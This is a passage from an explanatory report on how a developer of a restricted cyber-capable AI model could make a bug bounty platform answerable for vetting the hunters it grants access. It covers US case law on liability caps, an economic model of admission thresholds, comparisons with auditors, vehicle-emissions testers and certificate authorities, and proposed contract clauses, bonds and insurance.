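A false recommendation can sometimes make its author liable to outsiders too. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers wrote glowing references for a school administrator without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct against him. A student at his next school claimed that he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the former employers over misleading statements that created a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury.

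This case could help the injured patient, and it is probably the closest thing to a precedent for a platform that hides complaints about a hunter it recommends. It would be less useful to Eastfield in recovering its lost income. Because the decision concerned misleading statements, a platform that gave no opinion of the hunter would be safer than one that praised the hunter and left out the complaints.

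### When disclaimers fail in California

Because Marlow would have signed Quarry's terms, it needs to know whether a court would enforce them. California law governs Bugcrowd's customer terms, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code bars people from using a disclaimer or other contract term to escape responsibility for their own fraud, for deliberately injuring another person or their property, or for breaking the law.

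The California Supreme Court's *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025) extends the rule to caps on damages. New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to make it. New England Country Foods claimed that VanLaw secretly offered to sell Trader Joe's a copy of the sauce directly, and it sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages on top. Their contract excluded lost profits and capped other damages, so a federal trial court dismissed the case.

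A federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court whether such limits were valid. The California court unanimously held that a contract cannot limit damages for deliberate injury, even between companies that negotiated the terms. It did not decide whether VanLaw had deliberately injured anyone.

The court also explained how California treats less serious wrongs. Disclaimers generally cannot remove liability for gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care. They can remove liability for ordinary negligence unless the contract affects the public interest in certain ways. Section 1668 doesn't apply when a company has only broken a contractual promise, even deliberately.

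This last point is a serious problem for Marlow. If Quarry promised to report complaints and then chose not to, its only legal wrong might be a breach of contract. Marlow would need to show that Quarry also broke a duty independent of the contract, such as the duty not to lie. The California Supreme Court noted that a fraud claim in an earlier case about food disinfection equipment failed because the plaintiff had shown only a breach of contract.

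The table applies these rules to Marlow's $5 million loss and Quarry's $400,000 cap. It assumes that Marlow can prove its loss and has negotiated away the clause under which Quarry only has to repeat its work.

| What Quarry did | Likely effect of the cap in California | Most Marlow could seek |
|---|---|---|
| Lied about having no complaints on file | Void, if the lie was more than a broken promise | $5 million |
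| Ignored the complaints in a way that amounts to gross negligence | Probably void, if Quarry owed a duty apart from the contract | $5 million |
| Overlooked a complaint through ordinary carelessness | Probably valid between two companies | $400,000 |
| Deliberately broke a promise to report complaints | Valid, unless the term is grossly unfair | $400,000 |

The second row is less certain than the first. The court ruled only on deliberate injury, though it observed that courts tend to treat caps and complete disclaimers alike. Bugcrowd's terms also require an invalid clause to be enforced as far as the law allows, so a cap that was unenforceable for fraud would still apply to ordinary mistakes.

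### Why Delaware may be different

Quarry's terms follow HackerOne's, which are governed by Delaware law and require disputes to go to Delaware courts. Marlow could argue that California's rules should apply anyway if the contract had much closer ties to California, but it would probably have to persuade a Delaware court.

Delaware has no general equivalent of section 1668, and its courts are known for holding companies to the contracts they negotiate. But in *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to let the seller of a company limit its liability for its own deliberate lies in the sale contract. Marlow could use that decision if the statement about complaints appeared in its contract with Quarry and Quarry knew it was false.

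Marlow would be less certain of escaping HackerOne's cap in a case of gross negligence than it would be in California. Its chances would be poor in a case of ordinary negligence, because the cap expressly covers negligence.

Marlow's lawyer replies that Quarry is right about deliberate lies, may be right about gross negligence, and is wrong about the ordinary mistakes that worry her most. She still wants a signed agreement. She warns Marlow's managers that Quarry could reasonably expect to pay little or nothing for most misuse by its hunters. The managers ask how this might affect the number of people Quarry approves.

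## Estimating whether the platform will admit too many people

Marlow's economist can work out which hunters Quarry would profit from approving and compare them with those whose approval would do more good than harm, even though he cannot see how Quarry makes its decisions.

### A rule for admitting one applicant

Suppose a broker is considering one applicant. Let m be the broker's gain from admitting that person, q the probability that the person misuses the model, and s the broker's expected loss if misuse occurs. On average, the broker profits if

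m > q × s

or, dividing both sides by s, if q is less than m/s. This ratio is the broker's admission threshold, the highest probability of misuse at which it still finds it worthwhile to admit an applicant.

The loss s has to allow for the chance that nobody traces the misuse to the broker. Suppose a traced case would cost Quarry $500,000 in legal fees, lost customers and damages up to its liability cap. If investigators trace one case in ten, s is $50,000.

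For society as a whole, the threshold is V/H, and admitting an applicant does more good than harm if q is below it. V is the benefit to everyone of admitting the applicant, mainly from flaws that companies repair before criminals find them, and H is the harm to everyone if the applicant misuses the model. Both should include only what the restricted model adds, not work or damage the applicant could do with a public model.

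The economist has to invent most of his figures. He sets m at $300, the yearly fees from an average hunter on Quarry's list, and assumes that the cost of checking the hunter's reports cancels out any extra subscription sales. With s at $50,000, Quarry's threshold is 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. He puts V at $2,000 and H at $2 million, so society's threshold is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Quarry would therefore accept six times as much risk as it should.

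Suppose Quarry's whole list of 2,000 hunters divides into the groups in this table, and Quarry can tell the groups apart.

| Hunters | Probability of misuse | Quarry's expected gain per hunter | Society's expected gain per hunter | Expected cases of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 0.02% | $290 | $1,600 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.3% | $150 | −$4,000 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 2% | −$700 | −$38,000 | 1.00 |

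Quarry would reject the 50 most dangerous hunters and approve the other 1,950, but society would be better off if Quarry approved only 1,700. The extra 250 would earn Quarry $37,500, cost society an expected $1 million, and raise the expected number of cases from 0.34 to 1.09. Quarry could believe it was being careful because it rejected everyone who looked plainly dangerous, and still admit too many people.

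The gap arises because Quarry receives 15% of the benefit of admitting a hunter ($300 of $2,000) but bears only 2.5% of the harm ($50,000 of $2 million). It would widen if the harm grew and Quarry's loss did not. If the likely victim were a large hospital group and H were $20 million, society's threshold would fall to 0.01%, while Quarry's would stay at 0.6% unless its own loss also rose. The liability cap limits how far that loss can rise.

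Marlow's threshold may also differ from society's, because Marlow earns money when people use its model and would not pay for all the damage. Its managers should therefore not assume that a threshold they find comfortable is the right one.

### When the broker is too strict

A broker can also be too cautious under the same formula. Suppose checking a hunter's reports costs $280 of the $300 in fees, and the hunter brings in no new subscribers. Quarry's gain is then $20, and its threshold drops to 0.04%, below society's 0.1%. It would reject a hunter with a 0.06% probability of misuse because it would expect to lose $10, although society would expect to gain $800.

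With s at $50,000, the two thresholds are equal when m is $50. Nobody outside Quarry can tell whether m is above or below $50, because that depends on Quarry's checking costs and on how many subscriptions its sales staff can sell by advertising "thousands of AI-equipped researchers". At $200 a hunter, the yearly payment that Quarry requested would have raised m from $300 to $500 and the threshold from 0.6% to 1%.

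The same platform could be too strict with newcomers, who bring in little money, and too lenient with its most productive hunters. For a hunter who brings in $20,000 a year in fees, the formula gives a threshold of 40%. Nobody at Quarry would knowingly approve someone with a 40% chance of committing a crime, but the figure shows how little financial reason Quarry has to vet its best earners carefully, who are also the people able to do the most damage with a hacking model.

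The formula leaves out a lot. The two-thousandth hunter probably adds less to Quarry's sales than the hundredth, so m should fall as the list grows. A second scandal might cost more than the first. Quarry also doesn't know any hunter's probability of misuse, so its staff would have to guess from passports, bounty records and complaints.

### Paying for a better check

Quarry could improve its guesses by spending more on each applicant. Suppose 1,000 applicants submit similar applications, and five of them would misuse the model. For $150 per applicant, Quarry could interview each one and call two of their past customers, which would expose three of the five. The probability of misuse among the remaining applicants would fall from 0.5% to about 0.2%.

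Reducing the probability of a $50,000 loss by 0.3 percentage points is worth $150 to Quarry, exactly what the check costs, so Quarry would gain nothing by running it. For society, the same reduction in the probability of a $2 million loss is worth $6,000, or 40 times the cost. If investigators traced only one case in twenty, the check would be worth $75 to Quarry, which would then have a financial reason to skip it.

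The check doesn't make these applicants safe enough, though. With it, each admission would still cost society an expected $2,150, including the price of the check, compared with $8,000 without it. The check would be worth paying for if Quarry were going to admit the group anyway, but society would be better off if Quarry rejected the whole group or found a check that brought the probability below 0.1%.

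Platforms also have a legal reason not to vet hunters too closely. A platform that learns of an extortion complaint and approves the hunter anyway is in a much worse position in court than one that never asked. An interview may also turn up something ambiguous, such as an old dispute with a customer. The platform must then either turn away a possibly honest hunter or approve the hunter and keep a record that a victim's lawyer could use against it, and it can avoid both by not asking.

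### Auditors chosen by the plants they inspect

No real platform has supplied figures for m, q or s, so the economist looks for other businesses that earn money by approving people or companies while outsiders bear most of the harm from a bad approval.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

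Those plants could no longer pick their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

The old system produced mostly false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of the ordinary plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. Some auditors probably never took the measurements. Ordinary plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most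 common kind in the experiment, cost around 40,000.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones.

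In the economist's terms, the old auditors gained from approving a plant and risked little by filing a false report. They could in principle lose their certification, but few people checked their work. Quarry would also gain from approvals that outsiders find hard to check, and mistaken approvals would harm people who had no part in the decision.

But a plant hired its auditor to get a favourable report and could hire someone else if it didn't get one. Hunters don't pay Quarry for approval, and the customers who do pay Quarry would rather it kept criminals out. This difference should make a platform more careful than the Gujarat auditors were.

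The check would also be harder to repeat than a chimney measurement, which an engineer can take again ten days later. Nobody can measure a hunter's intentions, so a second reviewer could only establish whether Quarry had looked at the passport, the bounty record and the complaints, and drawn a reasonable conclusion from them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of their changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A developer that copied only the random rechecks could not count on an 80% improvement. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

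### Garages competing for drivers

A gatekeeper that depends on the people it checks can be too lenient, as in Gujarat. Competition between gatekeepers can add to the problem, as in vehicle testing in New York State.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract drivers with a discount. They stand to earn more from a driver's future repairs than from the test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

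Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with an increase of about 0.07 percentage points in a garage's pass rate. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, the increase is larger relative to the number that fail. Of every 100,000 cars, about 7,000 would normally fail, and one more nearby rival would let 70 of them through, or 1 in 100.

Other results make it unlikely that cars in areas with many test facilities were simply in better condition. Facilities that test only their own fleets, such as a police department's or a university's, didn't pass more cars when other facilities were nearby. The effect was also concentrated among cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests a mechanic can fake more easily. The researchers couldn't assign rivals at random, so their evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, but simple differences between neighbourhoods probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

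New garages responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had few regular customers and often failed, so they may have felt they had to please whoever came in. A young platform trying to build a crowd could be under similar pressure, so a developer might reasonably examine its approvals more closely than those of HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

Raising the official standard may not help if the gatekeeper can influence the result. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its vehicle emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change, which suggests that inspectors adjusted the results. If Marlow required "evidence of good conduct", Quarry's staff could similarly weaken the requirement by being generous about what counted as evidence.

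Hunters can use several platforms, so if Quarry refused access to a productive hunter, that person might take future findings to a rival that offered it. Even without this competition, having several platforms would give applicants more chances to be approved. If Marlow worked with four platforms, and each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a particular criminal, that criminal would have a 59% chance of getting in by applying to all four.

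The comparison has limits too. A driver pays the garage and wants only a pass. Hunters also care about rewards, interesting targets and prompt payment, so platforms have better ways to compete for them. Nobody will trace a child's asthma to one garage in Queens, but police would investigate an attack on a hospital and might find Marlow's logs. Quarry should therefore have more to fear from a bad approval than a garage does.

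### Certificate authorities and the threat of removal

A closer parallel to platforms and AI developers is the system browsers use to check that they have reached a real website, such as a bank's. Companies called certificate authorities confirm who controls a site and issue it a digital certificate. Website owners pay the authority, but browser users suffer if it vouches for an impostor. Google keeps a list of the authorities that its Chrome browser trusts. An authority that Google removes can no longer sell certificates that Chrome accepts, so most website owners would go elsewhere. Marlow would have similar power over Quarry because it could cut off Quarry's access to the model.

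Google used its power against Symantec, one of the largest authorities. In March 2017, Google wrote that Symantec had let at least four outside parties cause certificates to be issued, had not supervised them properly, and had not promptly disclosed evidence of their failings. By Google's count, at least 30,000 certificates were affected. Symantec replied, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, that only 127 were wrongly issued and that they harmed no consumers. Quarry's business accounts carry a similar risk, because they would let an approved company pass the model on to people whom neither Quarry nor Marlow had chosen.

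Google couldn't immediately stop trusting Symantec's certificates in Chrome, because Symantec had issued more than 30% of all certificates valid in January 2015. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal that would finish in October 2018, about 21 months after the first public complaint. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

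Smaller authorities have also had a lot of time before Chrome stopped trusting their new certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments at Entrust before Chrome did so in November 2024. Chrome also rejects certificates that Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock issued after July 31, 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons for this. Google left older certificates working in all three cases.

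*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) identified 531 false certificates that an intruder had created after breaking into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Attackers used one of them to intercept traffic meant for Google from roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered false certificates on July 19, 2011, cancelled the ones it knew about, and believed it had contained the problem. The public found out on August 28, when a Gmail user posted a warning his browser had shown him. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt 23 days later, on September 20.

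DigiNotar's collapse shows that losing trust can destroy a gatekeeper within weeks once the public hears of a serious failure. Before that, DigiNotar had known of the break-in for 40 days and stayed in business. Its failure was one of security, so the case is not evidence about whether certificate authorities approve too many applicants.

The expected loss s therefore depends partly on how easily everyone could manage without the broker. If Marlow cut Quarry off, 2,000 mostly honest hunters would immediately lose access to the model. In the public discussion of Google's plan for Symantec, one participant complained about the harm to innocent website owners, and Marlow would hear a similar complaint from hunters. Marlow could make its threat to cut a platform off more believable by working with several, so that none was indispensable. But that would also give rejected applicants more places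 to try, as New York's garages illustrate.

Certificates are much easier to check than hunters. A bank can look at a certificate for its own website and know that it never requested it. A certificate authority also confirms only that someone controls a site, not that the owner is honest. Quarry could verify every passport correctly and still approve a future criminal. Marlow would have trouble telling whether that was carelessness or bad luck, so it would find removing a broker harder to justify than Google did.

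### How much reputation restrains a platform

A platform's business depends on trust, so a scandal could cost it far more than any court would award. The economist's first estimate of a $500,000 loss may be too low for Quarry, which takes in $17.5 million a year. Suppose a traced case would cost Quarry a tenth of its $14 million in income from subscriptions and managed testing, and all $1.5 million of its income from AI developers. Its loss would be $2.9 million.

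With m still at $300, Quarry's threshold then depends on how often someone traces misuse to it.

| Chance of tracing misuse to Quarry | Expected loss s | Admission threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $290,000 | 0.10% |
| 5% | $145,000 | 0.21% |
| 2% | $58,000 | 0.52% |
| 1% | $29,000 | 1.03% |

At 10%, Quarry would be almost exactly as strict as society would want, but at 1% it would tolerate ten times too much risk. Reputation alone could make Quarry strict enough without the courts, but only if people find out about the misuse and connect it with Quarry's approval.

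A 2022 incident at HackerOne shows that a platform can act quickly to protect its reputation but may depend on someone else to alert it to a problem. An employee who checked incoming reports had been privately offering hunters' findings to customers, hoping to collect the rewards. The employee had access to the reports from April 4 and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack. On June 22, one of those customers told HackerOne that it had received a suspicious report. The report looked like a duplicate, and duplicates are common because two hunters often find the same flaw, but the customer doubted that this one was a coincidence.

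The Hacker News (2022) reports that HackerOne identified the employee and cut off their access to its data in less than 24 hours. It dismissed the employee on June 30 and published an account of the incident the next day. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022) adds that HackerOne traced the payments to a second account linked to the employee and contacted the customers whose reports the employee had opened. There was no sign that anyone had used the reported flaws in an attack.

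Risky Biz News was less impressed. It said hunters had suspected for years that HackerOne's staff stole reports, though nobody had published proof. It also pointed out that HackerOne released its account late on a Friday before a holiday weekend, and guessed that the company hoped for less press coverage.

HackerOne responded quickly and fairly openly, as one would expect from a company afraid of losing customers. But the employee had already had access for 79 days, and HackerOne investigated only because a customer was suspicious. That customer had the private report, knew that HackerOne handled its reports, and had every reason to complain. A hospital attacked with Marlow's model would have none of these advantages and would probably never have heard of Quarry.

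The incident also did HackerOne no obvious lasting damage, since its payouts to hunters were still growing in 2026. Customers may have thought the company handled it well, or they may have had no better alternative. If they would forgive a platform as readily for a badly chosen hunter, $2.9 million is too high an estimate of what Quarry would lose. The comparison is loose, however, because a hospital attack would be much more serious than a few stolen bounties. The incident was also a theft by an employee, so it is not evidence that HackerOne chooses hunters carelessly.

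### Looking for evidence from platforms themselves

Incentives and comparisons can show that a platform might be too lenient, but not that any platform is. Many companies resist profitable temptations because their staff are honest or their managers look beyond the next year's fees.

Direct evidence would have to come from platforms' own decisions, and very little of it is public. No published study appears to have rechecked a bug bounty platform's approvals the way Duflo and colleagues rechecked auditors' readings. Platforms publish some criteria, such as the background check for HackerOne Clear, but they don't routinely publish how many hunters fail, how often staff make exceptions, or how many approved hunters later break the rules.

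Publicly visible changes, such as HackerOne's wider identity checks and Bugcrowd's account bans, have mostly made platforms stricter. But they mainly deal with bad reports, so they don't show whether platforms are lenient about skilled hunters with worrying records.

Marlow couldn't learn much from a first year with no misuse traced to Quarry either, because that would be likely whether Quarry approved the 1,950 hunters in the economist's example or only the 1,700 safer ones. If one case of misuse in ten were traced, the chance of such a year would be about 90% with 1,950 hunters and about 97% with 1,700.

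Quarry's past decisions would be more informative. Marlow could compare hunters with similar complaints against them and see whether Quarry approved those who earned it $20,000 more often than those who earned it $300. A large difference would suggest that money was affecting its judgement. A low refusal rate alone would be ambiguous, because Quarry might be careless or have excellent applicants.

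Marlow asks how Quarry drew up its list. Quarry considered 2,140 hunters and left out 140. Of those, 95 had not passed an identity check and 45 had no accepted finding. It rejected nobody for misconduct. When Marlow asks why, Quarry says it never searched its complaint files because neither of its two criteria required it to.

The economist doesn't treat this as proof of leniency, since Quarry applied the criteria it had described and hid nothing when asked. But searching its own files would have taken Quarry little effort, and it hadn't thought that worth doing. He tells Marlow's managers that he can't measure q, but that a contract could change both what Quarry gains from each approval and what it loses from a careless approval. They ask the lawyer to draft such a contract.

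## Writing a contract that makes the platform answerable

Marlow's lawyer looks for an existing contract to copy. Anthropic has one for companies that use its restricted models to serve customers, the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, but has not published it or included it in its public list of terms. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers see any extra terms for a restricted programme only when they are about to join. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the addendum makes a partner pay for misuse, buy insurance or open its records. Anthropic's general contract for partners, the *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, is public.

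A company applying to offer a managed service must give Anthropic a security contact and the name and title of the company officer who signs off. In an earlier version of the rules, from October, Anthropic also asked the company to confirm six security commitments but did not list them there. The lawyer borrows the idea of a named officer and drafts the rest herself.

### Replacing the standard terms

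Quarry's standard terms would defeat almost any promise she added, so she deals with them first. One common approach is a general rule about conflicts between documents. VEIC's *Vendor / Third-Party Security Requirements Addendum*, for example, gives priority to whichever requirement better protects the company's data and systems. That works well for passwords and encryption, where people can usually agree on which rule is stricter. It works less well for money, because Quarry could argue that a liability cap has nothing to do with protecting systems. The lawyer therefore names the terms she is replacing:

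> This agreement overrides Quarry's standard terms. If Quarry breaks this agreement, Marlow may claim against Quarry, and not only against a hunter. Marlow may claim money as well as have the work redone, and must claim within two years of discovering the breach. Marlow does not indemnify Quarry for what hunters do. California law applies.

She chooses California because its courts are more likely to strike down a cap that protects a company from its own fraud or gross negligence. The clause requires little except time, though Quarry may worry that its other customers will ask for the same. The clause fails if the lawyer overlooks a term. For example, if she removed the restriction on claims but left in the 30-day deadline, Marlow's right to bring a claim would usually expire before anyone noticed the breach.

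The next clause defines Quarry's role, because its letter called pass-through access a recommendation and it might do so again in court:

> Quarry decides which hunters may use the model. It gives each person one permanent number, and only that person may use the login. Marlow operates the model and its safeguards.

This clause stops a business from quietly sharing one account among ten people. It also removes some ambiguity that was useful to Quarry, since an injured outsider could cite the clause as evidence that Quarry had taken on the job of protecting others. The clause would lose much of its value if Marlow's staff began approving hunters by email because Quarry was slow, since Quarry could then say that Marlow had made the decisions.

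### Specifying the checks

If the contract promised only "appropriate vetting", Marlow could end up arguing after an attack about what that meant. AI developers and platforms set more specific terms when they buy services themselves. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to verify workers' identities, train them every year and, where the law allows, screen the backgrounds of those who will handle OpenAI's data or support the supplier's work. Bugcrowd's terms for firms that work on its behalf let it require additional background checks, at the firms' expense, if a customer wants them. Neither document covers hunters, but both make it harder for a platform to call detailed checks unreasonable.

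The lawyer's version is aimed at what Quarry failed to do when it drew up its list:

> Before approving a hunter, Quarry will verify the hunter's identity, search all open and closed complaints about the hunter, interview the hunter and call two past customers. If any complaint alleges threats, extortion or access without permission, Quarry will send the file to Marlow and wait for Marlow's decision.

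She leaves out criminal-record checks for now. They would catch only people with convictions, and hunters in some countries would have trouble getting one.

These checks would cost $300,000 for the whole list, at the economist's estimate of $150 per hunter. They also weaken Quarry's legal reason for not looking at its complaint files, because not looking would now breach the contract. But a checklist still has gaps, and a hunter who boasts in a private chat about breaking into hospitals would pass every item on it unless someone told Quarry.

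Quarry must also warrant that it has done the checks, which gives Marlow a different claim from the one it has under the promise to do them. In California, a liability cap usually still applies to a broken promise but not to fraud. Marlow could allege fraud if an officer knowingly stated that Quarry had searched the files when it hadn't.

> Each month, Quarry's named officer will give Marlow a signed list of newly approved hunters and state that Quarry completed every check on each of them, whether its staff or software did the work.

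The last few words are there because HackerOne's 2024 customer terms exclude the output of AI features from its warranty. A platform that screened hunters with an AI system might try to rely on a similar exclusion. The officer will need perhaps half a day a month to examine a sample of the files, and may be tempted to sign without reading any. The signature stops senior managers from saying later that nobody told them, though it doesn't make the checks better.

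### Responsibility with or without fault

Marlow could make Quarry strictly liable, which means Quarry would pay whenever an approved hunter misused the model, however careful Quarry had been. Marlow would not have to prove what went wrong inside Quarry, and Quarry would have a reason to act on suspicions that no checklist covers.

Technology companies sometimes accept responsibility of this kind. Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts* quotes an agreement in which OpenAI accepts liability, up to its liability cap, for the firms it uses to process customers' data, as if it had done the work itself. But Quarry has far less control over its hunters than OpenAI has over those firms, which it binds by contract to handle the data in particular ways.

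Strict liability also discourages honest reporting. If Quarry discovered that a hunter it had checked thoroughly was selling attacks, reporting the hunter would mean having to pay. Under fault-based liability, Quarry would pay only if it had broken one of its duties, so a careful platform could report a bad hunter without fear. But Marlow would have difficulty proving fault, because most of the evidence would be in Quarry's files.

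The lawyer chooses fault but makes Quarry prove that it was careful:

> If an approved hunter misuses the model, Quarry will pay Marlow's resulting losses unless records made at the time show that Quarry completed every check and followed the rule on sending files to Marlow.

Quarry will have to keep better records, which adds to the cost of each approval. The clause could also reward good paperwork more than good judgement. A platform could fill in an interview form after a two-minute call, much as the Gujarat auditors reported readings they had probably never taken.

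### A cap that fits the loss

Raising the cap alone would not help Marlow much, because Quarry's standard terms also exclude lost profits and indirect losses. The lawyer sets the new cap at $3 million, enough for the investigation and the settlement in the $5 million example, and makes sure that both count:

> Quarry owes Marlow up to $3 million a year for breaches of this agreement, separately from any other cap. Investigation costs and reasonable payments to people harmed are direct losses. No cap applies if Quarry knowingly gives Marlow false information or hides a complaint.

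Marlow would still bear the lost profit. Quarry can't estimate how many customers Marlow might lose after a scandal, so it would probably charge a great deal to insure against that loss.

A $3 million payment would take about 17% of Quarry's yearly income. The lawyer could ask for a $30 million cap, but Quarry would go bankrupt long before paying that much, and its managers would be no more careful to avoid a $30 million debt than any other debt that would bankrupt the company.

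### Paying for checks instead of approvals

Quarry had asked for $200 a year per active hunter, or $400,000 for the full list. Marlow instead offers a fixed $400,000 a year to check up to 2,000 applicants, however many Quarry rejects.

The total is the same, but the fixed fee leaves Quarry's admission threshold, the highest probability of misuse it would find worth accepting, at 0.6%. The payment for each hunter would have given Quarry an incentive to raise it to 1%.

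A fixed fee creates a different temptation, which is to do less work and keep the money. Marlow therefore pays every quarter and can withhold $150 for each approval that Quarry can't document:

> Marlow will pay Quarry $100,000 a quarter, regardless of how many hunters Quarry approves. Marlow may deduct $150 for each approved hunter whose file does not show every required check.

Several AI developers could go further and pay into a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial. The fund would pay each platform a flat amount per review and could assign applicants to platforms at random. A platform would then have less reason to please any one developer, and a rejected hunter could not simply pick another platform. But competing developers would have to agree on the checks and the price, someone would have to run the fund, and a hunter might be assigned to a platform that knew nothing about them. Marlow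 has only one platform and no partners, so it uses the fixed fee.

The fee doesn't affect what Quarry earns from its other customers. Its sales staff still want a large number of approved hunters to advertise, and they will know which hunters bring in the most rewards. The lawyer adds a clause to keep them away from approvals:

> Staff who approve hunters will not report to the sales department or receive bonuses based on approvals, rewards or subscriptions. Quarry will record any attempt by sales staff to influence a decision, and will not advertise the number of hunters it has approved.

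Quarry dislikes the advertising ban, which takes away a selling point. The rest would burden it little but would be easy to evade. In a company of Quarry's size, the chief executive runs both groups and could let the reviewers know what she wants without writing anything down.

### How large a bond

A right to $3 million is worth little if Marlow must spend years in court to collect it. A bond is money or a guarantee that Quarry sets aside in advance and forfeits if it breaches stated duties. Bugcrowd has a weak version of this with its service providers. After it notifies a provider of a claim, it can withhold, as security, money it owes that provider, though it may owe very little.

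The economist works out the size of the bond from his admission rule, gain divided by expected loss. He wants to lower Quarry's threshold for an average hunter from 0.6% to society's 0.1%. With a gain of $300 per hunter, Quarry's expected loss from misuse must rise from $50,000 to $300,000, because

$300 ÷ $300,000 = 0.1%

This means adding $250,000. Quarry can forfeit the bond only when someone detects the misuse and connects it to Quarry's approval. If that happens in one case out of four, the forfeiture must be four times as large:

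$250,000 ÷ 0.25 = $1 million

The size of the bond depends heavily on the detection rate. It would have to be $2.5 million if only one case in ten were detected, and $500,000 if half were. The economist also simplified by keeping the loss at $50,000, a figure he had based on investigators tracing one case in ten. Better tracing would raise that loss. Allowing for this would reduce the bond to $700,000, but he keeps the larger figure because he doubts that detection will be as good as one in four.

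Because the lawyer has chosen fault-based liability, the 0.1% threshold applies only when Quarry has broken a duty. Quarry can't lose the bond over a hunter it has checked properly, so its threshold for that hunter is still 0.6%. The rule about sending files to Marlow is therefore very important. Suppose the 250 hunters with a 0.3% probability of misuse in the economist's example have serious complaints on file. If Quarry approved one of them without asking Marlow, it would gain $300 but face an expected loss of $900, so it would do better to send the file.

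The bond is much too small to influence Quarry's decisions about the hunters who bring in the most money. A hunter who brings in $20,000 a year would still be worth approving at a 6.7% probability of misuse, even if Quarry had skipped the checks. The lawyer therefore requires Marlow's consent for any hunter who brings in more than $3,000 a year.

> Quarry will provide a $1 million bank guarantee. The bank will pay Marlow the full amount if an independent arbitrator finds that Quarry broke a duty in approving or supervising a hunter who then misused the model. The payment counts toward the $3 million cap. Quarry will restore the guarantee within 30 days or stop approving hunters.

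If a bank charged 2% a year for the guarantee, Quarry would pay $20,000. Setting aside cash would cost more, because Quarry couldn't use the money for anything else. The arbitrator protects Quarry from a developer that wants to seize the bond on weak evidence.

A court might still refuse to enforce the clause, because US courts generally reject a sum agreed in advance if it is a penalty and not a reasonable estimate of the loss. The economist multiplied by four because most misuse goes undetected, and a judge could see that as punishment. The lawyer therefore records in the contract that one hospital attack could cost Marlow $3 million before any lost profit, which makes $1 million look modest. She also bars Marlow from taking the whole bond for a late form that harmed nobody.

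### Whether insurance would pay

Quarry suggests insurance as a cheaper alternative to the bond. *Ten Cyber Insurance Pitfalls Every Producer Should Know* (Gallagher, 2026) notes that cyber insurance has no dominant standard form, so the lawyer has to read the actual policy.

Cyber policies commonly pay for events such as a break-in to the policyholder's own systems. In the hospital example, the hunter attacked someone else with a login that Quarry had issued, and nobody broke into Quarry. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) describes a similar problem with autonomous AI systems, which may cause harm after entering a network with valid credentials. Coverage can depend on how the policy defines terms such as "unauthorized access". Quarry would probably have a better chance with technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's professional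 services.

Even that kind of policy may exclude a lot. Coalition (2026) arranged a policy for the town council of Barton-upon-Humber in England that shows what to look for, although the council is not much like Quarry and didn't buy the technology errors cover. Unless the buyer adds them back, the standard exclusions include:

- bodily injury, which could rule out a claim by the patient whose scan was delayed;
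- contractual liability, which could rule out the bond and anything else that Quarry owes only because it signed Marlow's contract;
- prior knowledge, which the insurer might raise if Quarry's managers knew about the two extortion complaints before buying the policy;
- fraud by a senior executive, which could apply if the named officer knowingly signed a false list.

The hunter's crime would not necessarily void Quarry's cover. A typical exclusion applies to dishonest or criminal acts by the insured (PropertyCasualty360, *Dishonesty exclusion examples*, 2008). If hunters are independent third parties, as platforms insist, then the hunter is not the insured and Quarry could still claim for its own carelessness. The lawyer would want to check that the policy doesn't count contractors or platform users as insured.

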